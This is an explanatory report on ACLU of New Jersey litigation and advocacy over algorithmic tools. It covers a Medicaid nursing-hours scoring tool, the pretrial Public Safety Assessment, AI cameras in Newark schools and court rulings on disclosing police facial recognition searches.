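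A Horizon nurse reviewed J.R.'s records, including 527 pages of nursing notes and a doctor's letter requesting round-the-clock care, but did not examine J.R. in person. She then rated the child's needs on a scoring tool from the company Milliman Care Guidelines. The total corresponded to 4 to 7.9 hours of care a day. A Horizon medical director approved 24 hours a day for two months, 16 for one month, and eight after that. When the family appealed, the insurer wrote that "nursing hours are determined by scoring of this assessment". The state later said that staff used the score together with clinical judgment, but the final eight hours were only a tenth of an hour above the scored range.

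Reisman argued J.R.'s appeal in December 2023, with Alexander Shalom and Jeanne LoCicero on the briefs. They contended that the insurer had not adequately explained the cut, had relied on a standard nobody could ascertain and had disregarded the doctor. The National Health Law Program supported them with an amicus brief, a written argument from a group that is not a party to the case. The group's summary, *AMICUS*, called the tool secret and said that J.R. had not received the scoring criteria even for her appeal.

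The court ruled against J.R. on February 5, 2024. It found the insurer's letters adequate and noted that she had already had a hearing with a lawyer, the right to call experts, and discovery, when one side must hand over information to the other. The nurse had considered the doctor's letter. The judges also said that J.R. had not laid the groundwork at the hearing for a challenge to the tool's medical reliability. They reviewed the state's decision under a deferential standard, and their ruling is not binding in other cases and does not establish that the tool measures a child's needs accurately. J.R. kept her 24-hour care throughout the litigation.

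One family had to produce evidence about a commercial product's reliability. Under the 2018 framework, the agency would have sought that evidence from the vendor in advance.

### Pretrial risk scores

New Jersey nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017 and adopted the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures developed with outside experts. Police usually run it within 30 minutes of an arrest, according to Mapping Pretrial Risk's *PSA New Jersey*. It uses nine factors to score the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from one to six. It also flags an elevated risk of violence. A state framework combines the scores with New Jersey law to produce a recommendation, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The judge considers the recommendation and other information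 when deciding whether to release the defendant.

Under the old system, 12% of people in New Jersey's jails in 2012 were there only because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less, MDRC reported. On October 3, 2018, after the change, the pretrial jail population was 6,000 lower than six years earlier, with no significant change in court appearance and no meaningful effect on rearrests, according to the ACLU of New Jersey's summary of the courts' report. *The Facts on New Jersey Bail Reform*, from Arnold Ventures, reports a 20% fall between 2015 and 2022. Arnold Ventures funded the tool, but ACLU-NJ also regarded the reform as a success.

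The project's concern was race. In August 2022, the ACLU of New Jersey wrote that Black defendants made up 54% of the jail population both before the reform and five years later. It argued that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods leads to more arrests and so to higher scores. Bias could plausibly enter this way, but the 54% figure cannot prove that it does. If a jail population of 10,000 fell to 6,000 and the share stayed the same, 2,160 fewer Black people would be in jail, but the disparity would remain. The tool also does not account for all of the actual decline in the jail population. *Tremendous Positive Change*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, notes that the state also issued more summonses in place of arrests, set speedy trial deadlines and created pretrial services. The project also asked whether nine factors could give a defendant due process, but did not answer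 the question.

### Reisman's case against the questionnaire

Reisman's broadest argument is that scoring people leaves out their individual circumstances. He told the New Jersey Monitor in a 2022 interview, quoted by Skadden Fellowships, that "when you flatten the evaluation of a person's circumstances to a questionnaire", you force people to fit one model of a perfect domestic violence survivor or of a patient who needs 24-hour nursing. He thought more open-ended assessments might capture their situations better.

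The nursing case supports his argument best, because the hours followed the score so closely. The argument is weaker for pretrial decisions, where a judge also hears from both sides. And the domestic violence staff the Rutgers team consulted had already used a less structured assessment and found it too subjective. An open-ended interview may capture more of a survivor's life, but the result may also depend more on the interviewer.

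In the Advance Local interview, Reisman said that such tools were well-intentioned and could make government more efficient, but that outsiders could not tell whether they worked or treated people fairly. He wants the public to have enough information to argue for abandoning a tool as well as for improving it. ACLU-NJ already wanted police facial recognition banned. No statement by Reisman on the risks of more advanced AI, or on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was found in his articles and interviews.

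### Cameras in Newark's schools

Reisman raised similar concerns about the Newark school district's 2023 plan to buy more than 7,000 cameras, about one for every five students. The cameras would use artificial intelligence to recognize people and objects such as guns. He warned in Chalkbeat's *Artificial intelligence could come to Newark public schools* that they could misidentify students and invade their privacy, and that schools might spend millions on tools they did not need or that "might actively harm students". Nearly 90% of the district's students were Hispanic or Black, and ACLU-NJ feared the cameras would make more errors on people with darker skin.

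The district replied that it wanted to improve security, not penalize students. The teachers' union president did not object as long as the cameras stayed out of classrooms and teachers' lounges and the district maintained them. State law set few limits, and a bill to restrict government use of facial recognition had failed. By May 2024 the district planned to install the cameras that summer for $12 million, according to WBGO's *Newark schools to get more than 7000 A-I surveillance cameras this summer* (2024). Reisman told the station that facial recognition systems learn from examples of faces, and he blamed the limited examples many developers use.

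### What had changed by 2026

The project made the scoring tools easier for the public to learn about, but there is no public sign that it changed them. J.R. lost her appeal, and New Jersey was still deciding cases under the Family Violence Option in 2026. The state's civil rights division started its own Algorithmic Fairness Project. *Civil Rights and Technology*, from the New Jersey Attorney General's Office, describes that project as covering automated decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit, and does not credit ACLU-NJ's project. The clearest legal change came in June 2026, when the state Supreme Court ruled that defendants were entitled to information about the use of facial recognition.

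## Facial recognition cases in New Jersey's courts, 2022–2026

In February 2022, the New Jersey Attorney General's office asked for public comments on how police should use facial recognition. The ACLU of New Jersey (2022) and 25 partner organizations responded in March by calling for a total ban. While the state considered a policy, its courts took up the narrower question of what prosecutors must tell a defendant about a facial recognition search that police ran while investigating him.

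### How a police search works

The judges who decided *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the first of these cases, described a search in roughly these steps:

1. An operator chooses a probe image, the photograph that police submit to the system. It is often a still from a surveillance camera, and the operator may correct the lighting, sharpen details or even change the facial expression.
2. The software converts the face into a "faceprint", a coded map of the distances between its features.
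3. It compares this faceprint with others in a database, such as a collection of arrest photographs, and gives each one a similarity score.
4. It returns a candidate list, with the highest scores first.
5. A person decides which candidate, if any, to pass on to investigators.

A high rank means only that the software scored a photograph as more similar to the probe image than the others in the database. The two photographs may still show different people. If the police set the system to return ten results, somebody will come first even when the person they want is not in the database. If the results show ten different people, at least nine are the wrong person. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the later *Miles* case, said that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full. He also said that the scores depend on each system's algorithm and are not a statistical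 measure of confidence in the usual sense. A score of 90 out of 100 would not mean a 90% chance that the system had found the right person.

The *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Civil Liberties Union*, which Reisman and his co-counsel wrote for *Miles* in May 2025, reviewed research on facial recognition errors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition algorithms, had found that some performed well on good photographs. On low-quality images, error rates often exceeded 20% even for the more accurate algorithms. In 2019, NIST also found that some algorithms produced about 100 times as many false matches for East African faces as for white ones.

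Human review does not reliably correct these errors. In one experiment the lawyers cited, the right person was missing from the candidate list, but laypeople still picked somebody more than half the time, and trained examiners nearly a third.

### *State v. Arteaga*

In November 2019 a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, struck an employee with a handgun and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the surveillance footage to a state intelligence center, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD). A detective there made a new still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". New Jersey detectives then showed two store employees his photograph and five others, and both employees picked him. One of them had not been there during the robbery but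 believed she had seen the robber earlier.

New Jersey's discovery rules require prosecutors to disclose anything relevant to the case. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 US Supreme Court decision, they must also disclose important evidence that favors the defendant, including evidence that would undermine a witness. Arteaga's lawyers requested thirteen items, ranging from the name of the software to its source code. Prosecutors supplied two, and in May 2022 the trial judge refused to order disclosure of the other eleven.

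The state public defender's office took the case to the Appellate Division. Reisman was one of eight lawyers on an amicus brief for the ACLU, ACLU-NJ and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. They argued that the NYPD had run the search on New Jersey's behalf, so New Jersey prosecutors had a duty to get the information from the department.

In June 2023 the three appellate judges agreed and ordered prosecutors to supply the remaining eleven items. They reasoned that if the software picks the wrong man, police may build a photo array around him, and the witness will have no chance to choose the real robber. They did not exclude the employees' identifications, however, because they thought the procedure, though flawed, was not unreliable enough to justify that.

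Arteaga never received most of what he had won. Prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the match had been made in another state, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). He could no longer prove his alibi because the witness had died, and he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty to go home to his children, and no court ever tested whether the match was correct.

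Tamar Lerer, who heads the public defender's forensic science unit, told New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply. They said they had no information about the software and told defense lawyers to subpoena it themselves. Reisman blamed the way police acquire and share these systems. He said the systems usually involve agencies in several states, which makes it hard to learn how they work or where they fail.

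### The wrongful arrest of Nijeer Parks

Reisman also worked on a civil case about a false match. In January 2019 a man suspected of shoplifting at a hotel in Woodbridge, New Jersey, gave police a fake driver's license and fled. Police sent the license photograph to an investigator in New York State, who ran a search and named Nijeer Parks as a "possible hit". Police arrested Parks, who spent ten days in jail. He had been 30 miles away at the time of the incident and had a receipt for a money transfer to prove it. Reisman wrote in an article for ACLU-NJ that the suspect had left behind fingerprints, a water bottle with his DNA and a sneaker, but that police did not follow up these leads before arresting Parks.

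After Parks sued, Reisman wrote the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) with Nathan Freed Wessler of the national ACLU and two ACLU-NJ colleagues. They urged the federal court to let the case go to trial. In its case summary, *Parks v. McCormac* (2024), the ACLU also accused the police of hiding weaknesses in the facial recognition search from the judge who approved the arrest warrant. Parks later settled with the township for $300,000, but the settlement set no rule for other police departments.

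### The investigation of Tybear Miles

The case that reached the state's highest court, *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), began with the fatal shooting of Ahmad McPherson in Jersey City on June 5, 2021. No camera recorded the shooting itself. The facts below come from the opinion.

The next day, police showed a confidential informant footage recorded two blocks away, a few minutes before officers received the report of gunfire. The informant had not seen the shooting but recognized two men in the footage as "Fat Daddy" and "Parkz", and gave police their Instagram usernames. An officer ran Fat Daddy's profile picture through a facial recognition system belonging to the New York/New Jersey High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA), a joint program of federal, state and local agencies. He reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. Police later showed the informant a mugshot of Miles, and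 the informant identified him as Fat Daddy.

Police then interviewed people who knew Miles or the neighborhood. His sister and his ex-girlfriend identified him in stills recorded about 90 minutes before the shooting. A local man recognized "Fat Daddy" in footage from the same camera. None of them had seen the shooting, and nobody identified Miles as the gunman. A bystander at the scene had given an officer a note giving the shooter's last name as Collins.

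Miles's lawyer, Joel Silberman, requested the same thirteen items that Arteaga had sought, and the trial judge ordered prosecutors to supply them all. They produced four pages of results, apparently from two searches. In one, five different photographs of Miles filled the first five places. In the other, he ranked eighth of ten, which the officer's phrase "positive match" had left out. The State Police had no record of any request in the case, and the public defender's office said the source of the results was unclear.

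Prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in March 2025, according to the docket kept by New Jersey Courts (2025).

### The arguments before the Supreme Court

On March 30, 2026, Reisman argued for the ACLU, ACLU-NJ, the Innocence Project and the Collaborative Research Center for Resilience, a nonprofit project that studies government technology. He had written their brief with Ezra Rosenberg and Jeanne LoCicero of ACLU-NJ, Wessler, and Maithreyi Nandagopalan of the Innocence Project. The groups asked the justices to uphold the trial judge's entire order and to require prosecutors always to disclose information about a search that police used to identify a defendant as a suspect.

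They argued mainly that prosecutors should not get to decide which parts of their own investigation are irrelevant, because prosecutors know little about the defense's plans and have an interest in winning. The lawyers also doubted that a witness could independently confirm a match, because the software is designed to find people who look alike, so a wrong match may also look right to the witness.

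The lawyers argued that the defense needed basic facts about the software, including its version number and test results. A New York City inspector general's report had identified the HIDTA system as a product of DataWorks Plus, whose software had contributed to three known wrongful arrests in Detroit. Without the version number and test results, Miles's lawyer could not find out whether Jersey City police had used the same algorithms involved in those arrests. The lawyers also argued that an officer who logs directly into a shared system makes its operators part of the prosecution's team, and that a vendor's trade secrets cannot override the right to a fair trial.

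Hudson County prosecutors replied in their *Letter in Lieu of Brief* (2025) that most of this research concerned strangers who choose a face from an array. Miles's sister and ex-girlfriend knew him and had looked at surveillance images, not at a photograph from the search. The informant had also given police the ex-girlfriend's address and a description of her car, so officers could have found Miles without the software. Prosecutors did not plan to mention the search at trial. They accepted that they had to disclose the officer's report, the probe image and the candidate list, and said they had done so. Miles's lawyer could already use these to ask the officers why they had not investigated the other candidates.

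The prosecutors' argument is convincing about the sister, who is unlikely to have mistaken a stranger for her brother. Reisman and his co-counsel cited the case of Steven Talley, a Denver man whose estranged wife wrongly identified him in footage of a bank robbery, but one case does not show how often relatives make this mistake. The argument is weaker for the informant, because police showed them the mugshot only after the search had pointed to Miles. Even a correct identification would show only that Miles was near the scene.

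The other names on the list may also be less useful to Miles than they would have been to Arteaga. The probe image in Arteaga's case showed the robber, so any other candidate was a possible robber, while the image in Miles's case showed the owner of an Instagram account. A different match might mean that police had the wrong name for Fat Daddy, but it would not by itself suggest that someone else was the gunman.

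The Attorney General, who also took part as an outside party, thought it prudent to disclose "basic information" such as the image submitted, the matches found and the general context, but wanted defendants to show a "strong need" for anything more. The New Jersey State Association of Chiefs of Police (2025) wanted to limit source code access to cases where the search had created an intolerable risk of misleading a witness. It warned that small departments might lack the resources, or even the authority, to produce a vendor's information.

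### What the court ordered

On June 24, 2026, the justices ruled unanimously that prosecutors must identify the facial recognition tools they used and show how they used them. Justice Douglas Fasciale, who wrote the opinion, rejected a "mechanical application" of *Arteaga* because what a defendant may obtain depends on the facts of the case. But he added that in most cases a fair trial would require at least this basic information.

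The table shows how the ruling applies to the thirteen items.

| Item requested | Result for Miles |
|---|---|
| 1. Software's name, maker, version and year | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 2. Source code | Only if he shows a particularized need |
| 3. Facial measurements the software uses, and their weights | Not specifically addressed; same test as source code if proprietary |
| 4. Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
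| 5. Results in NIST's tests | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 6. Original probe image | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 7. Edited versions of the probe image | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 8. Matching database photograph, with its rank or score | Already partly supplied |
| 9. Explanation of the scores | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 10. Candidate list | Already partly supplied |
| 11. Database's size, sources and rules | Information about the database, with no details specified |
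| 12. Analyst's report and notes | Prosecutors must disclose |
| 13. Analyst's name and training | Prosecutors must disclose |

The New Jersey Supreme Court said Miles might need to know how police used the software so that he could question the identifications, challenge the quality of the investigation, or argue that somebody else was guilty. These reasons applied even though prosecutors planned to leave the search out of the trial.

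### The test for proprietary information

For source code and other proprietary material, the justices applied a test from *State v. Pickett*, a 2021 decision that Fasciale had written as an appellate judge. The defendant in that case wanted to examine the source code of a program that had linked him to a murder through DNA. The test has two steps:

1. Whoever wants to withhold the information must show good cause, namely that it is confidential or proprietary.
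2. The defendant must then show a particularized need, meaning a specific reason why this case requires it. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, including any support from an expert, and how specific the request is. The judge also considers whether a protective order or similar measure could safeguard the company's property, and any other relevant facts.

Miles's trial judge had skipped both steps and treated *Arteaga* as settling the matter. Arteaga had submitted a detailed expert statement, but Miles had none. His lawyer told the justices that he did not know whether the source code was "totally relevant to me". The justices reversed that part of the order but left Miles free to ask again.

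This sequence makes some sense because an expert can explain what is missing only after learning which product the police used. The source code may also be less useful than it was in *Pickett*. In a brief that prosecutors quoted, King wrote that the code and the list of facial measurements "would not be particularly useful" because modern systems rely on neural networks that people cannot readily interpret. Arteaga's expert had also wanted to know what data the software was trained on and how well it performed on comparable images. Some of that information could also be proprietary, and trial judges will have to decide when a defendant may see it.

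### Why both sides welcomed the ruling

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2026), Reisman called the decision "a really big win" against secret police technology. A spokesman for the Attorney General also welcomed the decision, because it confirmed that defendants have no automatic right to burdensome proprietary information.

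Reisman and his co-counsel won on their main point, that prosecutors cannot withhold basic facts about a search by saying they have other evidence. The justices also went further than the Attorney General's proposal, by requiring disclosure of the software's name, its performance figures and the analyst's qualifications. But they did not adopt the bright-line rule, and they refused to order disclosure of the source code.

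They also did not decide whether the HIDTA program counts as part of the prosecution's team. Arteaga's victory had gained him little because prosecutors said they could not get the information. If prosecutors say so again, the trial judge will choose the remedy. Excluding evidence would give prosecutors a strong reason to obtain the information, while accepting their explanation could leave Miles with little more than the four pages he already had.

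Defendants also can't use the ruling unless they know that a search took place. Reisman and his co-counsel cited a Washington Post investigation that found authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The Post had obtained records from police departments in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 investigations.

### Police use remains largely unregulated

The ruling governs what prosecutors disclose after charging someone. It does not limit when police may run a search, whose photographs they may store or how much other evidence they need before an arrest. In 2020 the state's attorney general barred police from using one product, Clearview AI. The 2022 request for comments had not led to a statewide policy by the time the court ruled. In 2024 the attorney general's office said it did not track how many of New Jersey's roughly 500 law enforcement agencies used facial recognition.

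ACLU-NJ wants more than disclosure. In his article on the Parks case, Reisman defended the call for a total ban and described facial recognition as "in practice, a misidentification machine". The known cases show that police can treat a weak lead as proof, but they can't support so broad a description. At least eight wrongful arrests nationwide have come to light, but nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many pointed to the right person. The Attorney General's office calls the technology a valuable tool for solving crimes. In 2024, a Minnesota judge excluded one program's results as unreliable but thought such searches could help solve cases that would otherwise go unsolved. Stricter rules on corroborating evidence might have prevented Parks's arrest without a ban, though ACLU-NJ also objects to the surveillance itself.

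In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed its own brief for disclosure, published an article on the case. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) welcomed the protection for defendants and carried the subtitle "What About the Rest of Us?" AI Now's 2018 proposal would have required agencies to disclose such a system to the public before using it. On the day of the ruling, Reisman told the reporter that he still did not know which government agency was ultimately responsible for the system police had used to search for Miles.
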